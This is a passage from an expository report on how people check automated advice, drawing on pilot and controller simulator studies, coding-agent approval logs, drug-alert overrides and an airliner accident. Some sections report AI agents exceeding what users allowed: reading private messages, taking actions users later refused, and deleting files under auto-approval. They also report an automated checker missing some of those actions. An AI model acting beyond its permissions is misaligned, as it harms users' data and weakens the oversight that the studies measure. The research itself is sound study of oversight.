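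Checking whether a discovery mattered made no difference to success in the kitchen, but it cut average planning time from 441 to 377 seconds per task. Letting the robot work during planning shortened the wait for each correction only slightly, from 127 to 118 seconds in the kitchen and from 147 to 135 on the grill, because the robot soon ran out of actions it could safely perform.

Much of the success came from error recovery. The model judged the urgency of a correction properly on its first attempt only 58.8% of the time. Something went wrong in 96 of the 140 tasks, but the robot still completed 85 of those. Automatic checks of the plan caught 179 of the 257 recorded failures before the robot acted on them, so it still had ample opportunity to recover.

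Even so, waiting about two minutes for each correction would use a quarter of the dispatcher's eight minutes. The experiment also had no operator and nobody working beside the robot. Someone sharing the kitchen would need to know which planned actions the robot would still carry out while it waited for the correction, or they might reach into the cupboard at the same time as its arm.

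## Simulator studies of pilots, dispatchers, controllers and crews

Software can repair thousands of plans in a computer experiment, but a person still has to approve a new route before an aircraft follows it. Simulators let researchers watch trained staff make that decision. Researchers can give every pilot the same storm, map and bad advice, which no airline would allow on a passenger flight.

### Three designs for replanning a flight

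In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues studied how 30 airline pilots changed their routes around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of flying experience. Their planning tool showed current and forecast weather on a map of the United States and compared up to four routes by flight time, distance and fuel. Each pilot spent about half of their three hours learning the tool, then replanned the same four flights.

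Ten pilots used each of three designs:

- Sketching: the pilot drew a route by clicking on points on the map, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- Constraints: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them.
- Automatic proposal: the computer also displayed a route as soon as the flight appeared on the screen. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain, and the pilot could use the other tools to look for a better one.

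### A route between two storms

Smith and colleagues chose the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio to see what pilots would do with bad advice from the computer. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some were too tall to fly over. The computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap as clear air. A western route was more reasonable, because summer storms in Texas can easily grow and join.

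One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten who had the constraints tool and four of ten who had the automatic proposal. Smith and colleagues write that the automatic proposal caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as sketching alone, but this compares four pilots with one. If the two designs were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. A study would need about 32 pilots per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 10% and 40%.

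The pilots also described their reasoning aloud while they worked, which gives better evidence of what went wrong. Several pilots who received the automatic proposal also produced a western route, but rejected it after seeing that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They then went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

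Smith and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation, because it describes only the result, that the pilot accepted a wrong proposal. These pilots had looked for an alternative. Their error was to rule it out on a single criterion and treat the computer's route as the default. Telling them to trust the computer less might have made them search longer without making them examine the eastern route more closely.

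The constraints tool could mislead pilots in another way. If pilots asked for no turbulence and no rain, which sounds like the safest request, the computer returned the eastern route between the storms, but if they allowed light turbulence and light rain, it returned the western one. Pilots could learn this only by trying both settings or by studying the storms themselves.

Pilots who did all the work by hand sometimes chose poor routes too. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it one point at a time, each time picking the point that looked farther from the nearest bad weather, and never compared whole routes. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketching pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots in the study planned the first part of the flight using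 the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without noticing.

### How hard the pilots searched

The designs also changed how many options pilots considered. The table shows how many of the ten pilots using each design examined more than one kind of route in detail, such as one north of a storm and one south of it.

| Flight | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
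| Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

On the Portland flight, the computer's help reduced how much pilots searched. On the Cheyenne flight, the pilots with an automatic proposal searched the most and still chose the poor route most often. The differences were statistically significant only on these two flights. The search count probably favours the automatic proposal, because the computer supplied one route and the pilot had to produce only one more, while a sketching pilot had to draw both.

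The Portland flight shows why the details of a search matter more than the number of routes. To draw a path north of the storm, sketching pilots had to enlarge the map and choose where to turn south, and they could then see that the most direct path passed close to the forecast storm. Some wondered whether the storm might move farther north than predicted, and six of the ten chose a path with more room. Most of the pilots who had the computer find a route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine. Half of those with the automatic proposal never displayed the airways. Both paths were reasonable that day, but drawing had made the sketching pilots look at where a forecast error would matter.

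### When the computer's proposal helped

On the Oakland flight, the detours north and south of the storm were almost equally long, but the southern one had a headwind, so it took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose it, compared with one pilot using constraints and none with the automatic proposal. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map.

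An airline choosing between these designs would have to weigh many small savings against an occasional serious mistake, so a tool that helps on most flights may still be a bad choice. Suppose an unnecessary detour costs $1,000 and a route between two severe storms costs $100,000 on average. If the Oakland results are typical of good proposals, proposing a route automatically saves 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 per flight. If the Cheyenne results are typical of poor ones, each poor proposal costs an extra 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000. The automatic design would be worthwhile only if fewer than one proposal in 76 was poor, though with ten pilots in each group, the true break-even point could be very different.

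On the Albuquerque flight, a storm was drifting slowly towards the northern route. A southern route kept clear of the storm but used about 2% more fuel. Seven of the ten pilots with the automatic proposal took the computer's northern route, as did five of ten in each of the other groups. The pilots disagreed about how much fuel the extra distance from the storm was worth. Neither route was clearly right, so a researcher can't count either choice as over-reliance.

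Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who replan flights as part of their job. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), which covers both the pilots and the dispatchers, concludes that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can change how they see the situation and compare the options. A poor suggestion can therefore lead to a poor decision. This is a problem for organisations that rely on a person to catch bad advice, because the advice can affect that person's judgement.

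Smith and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They also suggest that it warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. They did not test these designs, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one the computer had overlooked.

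### A second crew member

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review of empirical studies that found complacency among experts, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Most airliners have two pilots, but the review gives little reason to expect that one will notice when the other follows a wrong warning or misses an event that the automation failed to report.

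Two pilots may both read a message reporting an engine fire without looking at the engine's temperature, just as two dispatchers may check the same wrong fuel figure. The crew would gain more if one pilot were assigned to read out the temperature before the other shut down the engine, although the extra seconds could be dangerous if the fire is real.

### Controllers who disagreed with themselves

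Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep aircraft apart. If two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, one controller may turn the first behind the second, while another may turn both. A machine could therefore propose a safe solution that a controller dislikes because it isn't how she works.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving a conflict. Westin first recorded how sixteen experienced controllers solved a conflict that, without their knowing it, appeared four times in simulated traffic. In a later simulation, each controller received advice that seemed to come from an automated system but was a recording of either the controller's own solution or a colleague's contrasting one, which was also workable and safe.

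Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them more highly and responded to them faster than they did their colleagues' solutions, but they still disagreed with their own solutions in 25% of cases.

Westin looked for an explanation in three further studies. One tested whether controllers were biased against machines by giving five experienced controllers advice that supposedly came from either a person or an automated system. In a questionnaire they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their actions in the simulator showed no such preference. Five people are too few to rule out an effect.

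In another study, nine trainee controllers used two versions of a display, one of which showed more about how the conflicting aircraft affected each other. The trainees understood that version better and, when using it, more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed. A controller's solutions recorded on one display may therefore not match their preferences on another. If an organisation trains a machine to imitate its controllers, the machine's solutions could stop matching their preferences when the organisation updates their displays.

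The last study compared each controller's repeated solutions to the same conflict. Controllers were consistent about the general approach, such as whether to turn an aircraft in front of or behind the other one, but not about details such as whether to turn it left or right, or by how much. They also disagreed with each other about solutions. Each controller's inconsistency on details may explain some of the 25%, since a controller who turned an aircraft left last week might well turn it right today. A machine could match the controller's general approach and leave the exact heading to the controller. This would be consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people accept a forecast more readily when they can adjust it slightly.

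The result also makes rejections harder to interpret. Westin's controllers disagreed with about a quarter of their own safe solutions, so an airline whose dispatchers rejected a quarter of a planner's routes could not conclude from that alone that those routes were bad. Rejecting good routes also makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example of a quiet night, the dispatcher should check a planner that is right 95% of the time if her checks lead her to reject only 2% of its good routes. If they led her to reject 25%, the break-even accuracy would fall from 0.98 to about 0.944, and she would do better to accept the route unchecked.

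Westin's main experiment doesn't establish that a machine should imitate its operator. All the advice in it was safe, so it measured how to get good advice accepted. Westin warns that matching a person's style can increase trust and acceptance whether or not the system is reliable. A controller who always turns aircraft behind the traffic might accept that solution from a machine even when it is wrong. A machine that has learned from her decisions may also have learned her blind spots, which would make its agreement with her a weak check on her judgment. To measure this risk, researchers would have to give controllers both right and wrong advice in the controllers' own style.

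### Teams with an acted machine pilot

Pilots and controllers in these studies mostly judged one proposal at a time. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, instead studied teams that had to work with a machine continuously. Each team flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed ground targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled speed and altitude, and a photographer set the camera. They communicated by text message.

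A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, which the navigator and the photographer believed was an autonomous agent. The experimenter followed a script and used a limited vocabulary to imitate a software pilot from an earlier experiment. Having a person play the machine lets researchers control exactly when it fails, but the person may still show some human qualities, such as good timing, that give a better impression than real software would.

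The 22 teams were made up of 44 students aged 18 to 36, who trained for an hour and then flew ten 40-minute missions over two days. From the second mission on, each mission included an automation failure, in which one person's display stopped working properly for a particular target, and an autonomy failure, in which the pilot gave wrong information or did the wrong thing. In the last mission, a simulated attacker also took control of the pilot. A team counted as recovering from a failure if it still took a good photograph within the time allowed, which was about 400 seconds per failure, a little less than the dispatcher's eight minutes.

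The two common failures needed different kinds of communication. Demir and colleagues had found earlier that teams recovered from a broken display when all three members exchanged the missing information. When the machine pilot behaved incorrectly, the others had to send it repeated corrections. Training for such teams should probably include practice in both, since someone who is good at answering a colleague's questions may still stop correcting a machine too soon when it does not respond to the first correction.

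In the 2021 study, communication patterns were related to recovery from both failures, but trust in the pilot was related only to recovery from the pilot's own failures. This makes sense because someone who has lost a display mainly needs information from teammates, while someone correcting the pilot has to judge which of its statements to believe.

The study cannot show that better communication caused teams to recover, because a team that finds the problem quickly will also communicate differently from one that hasn't found it. The researchers recorded only whether each member had sent a message in each minute, so "you are 500 feet too low" counted the same as "OK". They asked about trust only after the fourth and tenth missions. Since every team went through the failures, the study also cannot separate the effect of the failures on trust from the effect of getting to know the pilot.

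Demir and colleagues describe an earlier study by Grimm and colleagues, also on remotely piloted aircraft. People's trust in the machine and reliance on it fell over time in the teams that performed well, and stayed about the same in the teams that performed badly. The better teams may have learned from the machine's failures. If so, training that aimed to keep trust high would have made them worse.

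### Should the machine speak first?

If a dispatcher studies the storm before the planner shows her a route, she might notice a problem she would otherwise overlook. The flight-planning study offers some support for this. Four of ten pilots took the poor route when it appeared at once, compared with one in ten when pilots had to draw every route. But the design that required drawing never proposed a route, so the comparison does not show what happens when a proposal arrives late.

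The constraints design is closer to a late proposal, because pilots could study the weather before asking for a route. Three of the ten pilots still chose the poor route. The groups were too small for the difference between three and four to be meaningful, but the result gives no reason to think that a short delay solves the problem. Baker and colleagues' drone experiment doesn't show whether a delay helps either, because its slower AI was also more accurate.

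Westin's experiment did not vary timing, but it suggests that when a person already has a plan, advice that matches it takes little thought, while advice that differs must be better by enough to justify a change. This could protect the dispatcher from a bad route or make her reject a good one. If she has already sent her own route to the crew, she has more reason to keep it because they have begun to act on it.

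On the remotely piloted aircraft, people didn't need a complete plan before the pilot acted. The navigator already knew the altitude and speed limits for each target, so she could spot a wrong figure from the pilot whenever it arrived. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had a complete plan of his own but no such limits to check against. The studies suggest that planning first matters less than having looked at the evidence that would expose an error.

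A machine can also help people assess a situation without recommending what to do. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of support for pilots who may have to divert. One recommends an airport in an emergency, and the pilot reasons backwards from the recommendation to decide whether it is right. The other helps the pilot assess the surroundings throughout the flight and gives no recommendation, to avoid biasing the decision. If an engine failed, a pilot with this second kind of support would already know which nearby airports had bad weather. Recommendations could still be added to this design, but the pilot would have been following the situation before receiving one.

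The planner could show the dispatcher the storms and have her choose north or south before it displays its route. This would take much less time than drawing a complete route by hand, since two of the pilots who sketched routes needed six or more attempts on the Cheyenne flight.

### What a simulator leaves out

The people in these studies ranged from pilots with up to 28,000 hours of experience to students with an hour of training. Smith and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and their hours of experience, type of flying or previous use of computers, but with only ten pilots per design, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The pilots were also all new to the planning tool. After a year with it, they might have learned that it ignored uncertainty in the forecast, or stopped checking it because it was usually right.

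As in the laboratory experiments, bad events were far more common than they would be at work. One of the four flight-planning cases had a poor proposal, and the remotely piloted aircraft teams dealt with a failure about every 20 minutes. Westin's controllers worked in an imagined future with more traffic and text-based links to pilots, and they could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude. The routes that the airline pilots chose were never flown, so although the researchers' judgement that the eastern route was poor is sound, the study did not show a storm closing the gap.

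Acceptance rates in a simulator are a poor predictor of what staff will do at work. When Alaska Airlines tried a route-planning system called Flyways for six months from mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, Aerospace America reported. On the simulated Oakland flight, all ten pilots with an automatic proposal went the way the computer suggested. Several differences between the two situations could explain the gap. The simulated pilots had a storm directly ahead and had to change course. Flyways often suggested improvements to a route that a dispatcher was already planning, such as a slight change that would save seven minutes. The dispatcher could ignore these and still have a good plan.

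## Records from deployed systems

The acceptance rate at Alaska Airlines came from dispatchers doing their normal work. Many organisations now record what people approve, refuse and later correct. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment could, but they rarely show whether the machine was right, so the acceptance rate alone may not distinguish careful operators from careless ones.

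Wrongly accepting a machine's output matters more when people have less time to reverse the decision. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, even weeks later. A doctor may see a drug alert in the middle of a consultation, and the patient may take the first dose that day. Mars rover planners have hours to check the day's plan, but once the rover starts work, they may have to wait until the next day to change anything.

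### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn these requests off, a setting Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

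Anthropic also sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns to find out why people interrupted and why Claude stopped by itself. These were the most common reasons:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gave missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| User | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | Had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
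| User | Wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| User | Changed the requirements | 5% |
| Claude | Offered a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude | Needed diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Claude | Needed a vague or incomplete request clarified | 13% |
| Claude | Needed passwords or other access | 12% |
| Claude | Asked for approval before acting | 11% |

At least one interruption in seven came from someone who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, so the number of interruptions is not a count of errors caught.

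Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In those sessions, users interrupted more often than Claude asked for clarification, in about 4.5% of turns compared with about 3%. The two studies cover different users and may not count questions in the same way.

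In the independent logs, counting only interruptions would also miss most of the users' corrections. Users waited for the agent to finish and then objected, corrected it or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, ten times as often as they interrupted.

### Skilled monitoring or habit?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Under the accept-or-check rule, the change would be sensible for someone who has learned that most of the agent's actions are harmless and easy to undo.

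More interruptions do not necessarily mean more supervision. Suppose a user must approve or refuse three actions in each turn, and has a 7% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others. She refuses at least one action in about 20% of turns and interrupts in another 5%. If she then turns off approval requests and interrupts in 9% of turns, her interruption rate nearly doubles, but the share of turns in which she steps in falls from 25% to 9%. Anthropic would have to report refusals and interruptions together to show whether experienced users step in more.

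Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. These users are unusually heavy users, too. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Occasional users appear only among the newcomers. Part of the change could therefore reflect what kind of person uses the tool heavily, rather than what people learn from experience.

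Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. It also used its own model to classify why people interrupted and how complex their tasks were. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting the sessions by hand. The counts of approvals and interruptions probably depend less on the model's classifications than the reported reasons for interrupting do.

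Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and that, over time, they can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*.

Users who accept 93% of requests may still be paying attention. Two users could each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and accept 93% by refusing 70. One might refuse all ten harmful requests and 60 others that she does not want. The other might refuse 70 at random and so, on average, stop fewer than one harmful request.

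To tell these users apart, a researcher needs requests whose right answer is already known. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the unauthorised ones, so they were clearly not approving everything blindly. A researcher who knew only their overall approval rate, about 73%, could not have told whether they were distinguishing between the two kinds of action or how many unauthorised actions they had allowed.

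The number of requests does not seem to be the whole problem. Another 35 people in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. The sessions also lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how people respond after a thousand requests.

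*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 working developers who use coding agents, gives some support to habit as an explanation. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews.

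In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less closely, and they were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or take other precautions. If experienced users were replacing approvals with better supervision, these developers might be expected to use more safeguards. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The survey relies on self-reports, so it cannot show how well they watched.

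For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, and time pressure. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a programmer approves every request because she is tired, software that learns to stop asking would continue to act without her approval after she has rested.

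An employer could test the two explanations by occasionally sending its programmers a request that they ought to refuse but that would do no harm if approved. If people with 750 sessions caught as many of these as people with 50, while spending less time on ordinary requests, that would be evidence of skill. For people on full auto-approval, the agent could start a simulated deletion, and the employer could measure how often they interrupted it before it finished. Approval times would help less, because people may approve a command quickly when they recognise it as routine.

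### What happens to the code afterwards

Programmers usually add code to a shared project through a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research which found that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study which found that when people do review AI-generated code, they go through 11.8% more rounds of comments than for human-written code.

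Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired merged code. They used a language model to judge each candidate and checked samples of its judgements by hand. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests had needed a confirmed fix. Over a shorter period for which they could compare agents with people, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

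Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so many errors stayed in the shared code for days. The agent that wrote the code also wrote 70% of the fixes, and people wrote 27%. These figures don't show who found the errors, because a person may have found one and told the agent to fix it. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and code from newer agents may need fewer or different fixes.

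A fix rate is also hard to interpret because people can fix only the errors they notice. The true gap is wider than the recorded one (3.7% against 2.3%) if people examine agents' code less closely after merging, and narrower if they distrust it and examine it more closely.

In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code an agent wrote reached a saved version of the project. Programmers kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all the saved code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. They might have kept more in the first case because the code suited them better, or because they looked at it less.

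Security scans suggest that less scrutiny is at least part of the explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the work and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. However, the projects people hand over entirely to agents may differ from the others, and the scanner reports possible weaknesses that attackers may never be able to exploit.

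A programmer's knowledge of the problem may help when an agent gets into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions. In sessions with errors, failed tests or similar trouble, novices achieved success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

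These differences may exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. Successful corrections by the user could therefore raise both ratings. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

Some agent actions are much harder to reverse than a change to code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show which files the script will delete. Because these were all reports of damage, they do not show how often automatic approval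 causes harm.

### Doctors who override alerts

Hospital prescribing systems alert doctors to problems such as harmful drug interactions. A doctor who continues despite an alert *overrides* it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss alerts that could prevent harm.

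Doctors should override alerts that are wrong or unimportant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of those alerts clinically insignificant.

Suppose doctors override 87 of every 100 alerts, and only eight of the 100 matter. At best, they follow all eight important alerts and five unimportant ones, and at worst, they follow 13 unimportant alerts and override all eight that matter. The override rate is 87% in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the doctors' trust is well calibrated.

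Even the share of overrides that reviewers consider justified can make doctors' judgement look better than it is. If the same doctors overrode alerts at random, about 92% of their overrides would be justified, because 92% of the alerts were unimportant, yet they would miss seven of the eight important alerts. A hospital has to measure how often its doctors override important alerts, which means examining patients' records for both the alerts they overrode and those they accepted.

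The hospital later redesigned the system, cutting the number of alerts by 75% and improving acceptance. That would leave about 12 alerts per admission. If the redesign kept all the important ones, roughly one alert in three would now matter instead of one in 12. Doctors should then accept a larger share of alerts even if they pay no more attention than before, so the higher acceptance rate does not show that the redesign relieved their fatigue.

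Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appears if the doctor opens that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished with it. Overriding it may be the only sensible response, and training doctors to take alerts more seriously would not help.

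Doctors can also override an alert to postpone a decision rather than reject the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In 650 of these overrides (88%), they selected a reason that deferred the decision: measuring the blood pressure again, reviewing the patient's record or talking to the patient. These are reasonable steps before changing a prescription, but they are also easy reasons to select in a hurry, and the selection does not show whether the doctor took the second measurement.

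Override rates for different kinds of case can be more informative than a single overall rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients who break the drugs down more slowly because of their genes. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but 4% in emergency medicine and 52% in family and internal medicine.

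Whether the patient had taken such painkillers before made an even bigger difference. Doctors overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%) for patients who had, but only 37 of the other 949 (about 4%). They were also somewhat less likely to override when the patient broke the drug down especially slowly (30% compared with 39%). These differences make it unlikely that doctors dismissed every alert by reflex. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again, but the figures do not show whether they were right.

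How a system presents an alert also affects what people do. A hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* divided its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. The overall rate was 33%, which a hospital could raise by issuing fewer reminders, without changing any doctor's judgement.

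These results do not show that a stronger alert makes doctors trust it more. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so doctors may have taken the mandatory alerts more seriously because the errors were worse. Doctors may also follow a strict alert because it is harder to override. In that case, the strictness increases reliance without changing trust.

### A Mars rover's day

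NASA staff used a program called MAPGEN to plan each day's work for Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004. The program could propose a schedule that respected limits such as the power available and which instruments could run together. If a planner moved one activity, MAPGEN adjusted the others only as far as the limits required, so planners had less to check before the deadline for sending the plan.

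This resembles on-line plan repair, but it took place before the rover carried out any of the plan, so staff could try an edit and undo it without moving the rover. Radio signals took several minutes to reach the rover, and staff usually sent new commands only about once a Martian day, so they had to allow for delays before the rover started. If they reserved an hour for a drive that took 40 minutes, the other 20 minutes could go to waste.

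Later missions moved more of these decisions on board. Software on Mars can choose some of the rocks that an instrument examines, and Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a planner that can reschedule activities when earlier ones finish early or late. If a drive ends 20 minutes early, the planner can detect this and use the spare time. Staff find out about some changes only after the rover has made them, so they have to decide beforehand which activities it may move and which limits it must never break.

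### What the records leave out

Logs record people's decisions but seldom show what they should have decided. For example, research that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from agents reflected a clear failure by the agent. Others can be rejected because, for example, somebody else has already solved the problem. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which inspected 717 pull requests by hand, concludes that merges and rejections alone are not enough to judge how well agents perform.

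The reason for an acceptance is usually missing too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that researchers have read a fast merge as a sign of either superficial review or confidence, and brief comments as either trust or inattention. Asking people to select a reason helps only if they select the true one. Many organisations also don't record what the agent did to reach its result. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

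Errors that nobody noticed are the hardest to study. Anthropic has built a checker that can approve or block Claude Code's actions in place of a person, and tested it on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excluded dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, and the checker might miss a larger share of those.

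An organisation can estimate how many errors it has overlooked by having two people separately check the same random sample of accepted decisions. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second person has found half of the first person's errors, so her 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together they have found 50, which leaves about ten that neither noticed. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

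## Accident and incident reports

Logs don't record errors that nobody notices. When an error damages an aircraft, however, investigators can often reconstruct it second by second from flight recorders, cockpit recordings, the crew's notes and the memories of the people involved. Their reports show in unusual detail what an operator could see when a check failed.

### A take-off weight 100 tonnes too low

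On the night of 20 March 2009, Emirates flight 407 was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 257 passengers and 18 crew. *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, describes how the first officer used a laptop to calculate the Airbus A340's take-off speeds and engine setting. He took the aircraft's weight, 361.9 tonnes, from its flight computer and added a tonne for last-minute changes. He meant to type 362.9 but typed 262.9, most likely because he hit the 2 instead of the 3 next to it.

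The laptop then calculated speeds and thrust for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter than the real one. The slip happened at about 21:59 and the take-off began at 22:31, so the crew, who were ahead of schedule, had half an hour to find it.

| Chance to catch the error | What the pilots could compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First officer sees the result | The engine setting with his own experience | He thought it looked wrong, but other tasks distracted him |
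| Captain checks the laptop | The typed weight with the flight computer's weight | He began the check, but the pilots skipped the spoken comparison |
| Captain reads back the settings | The settings he had entered with the first officer's notes | They matched, because both came from the laptop |
| Both pilots check the weight silently | The flight computer's weight with the notes | Neither noticed the error, if they did this check at all |
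| First officer reads two weights aloud | The flight computer's weight with the notes | He read out the intended weight instead of the one in his notes |
| Captain compares two speeds | 265 knots from the flight computer with 225 from the laptop | He hesitated, then accepted the speed |

When the first officer read the weights aloud, he correctly gave the flight computer's figure as 361.9. His notes listed the laptop's figure as 262.9, but he read it as "326.9", corrected himself to 362.9, and added a stroke to turn the written 2 into a 3. He believed he had miscopied the figure, but his copy was accurate and the laptop's figure was wrong. The captain therefore heard two weights that agreed, both read by the first officer.

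The last check compared two values for a speed that depends mainly on the aircraft's weight. They should have been within 2 knots of each other but differed by 40. Both began with 2 and ended with 5, and the ATSB suggests that the captain expected any difference to be in the last digit. The first officer also usually looked at the right-hand digits of a weight, because he had seen most errors there.

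A take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes did not look strange in itself, because the four pilots on board (two were there to relieve the others) had flown with take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes in the previous two months. Subtracting the aircraft's weight without fuel, 226.6 tonnes, would have been more revealing. The result would have been 36 tonnes of fuel for a 14-hour flight, when the aircraft was carrying about 135 tonnes.

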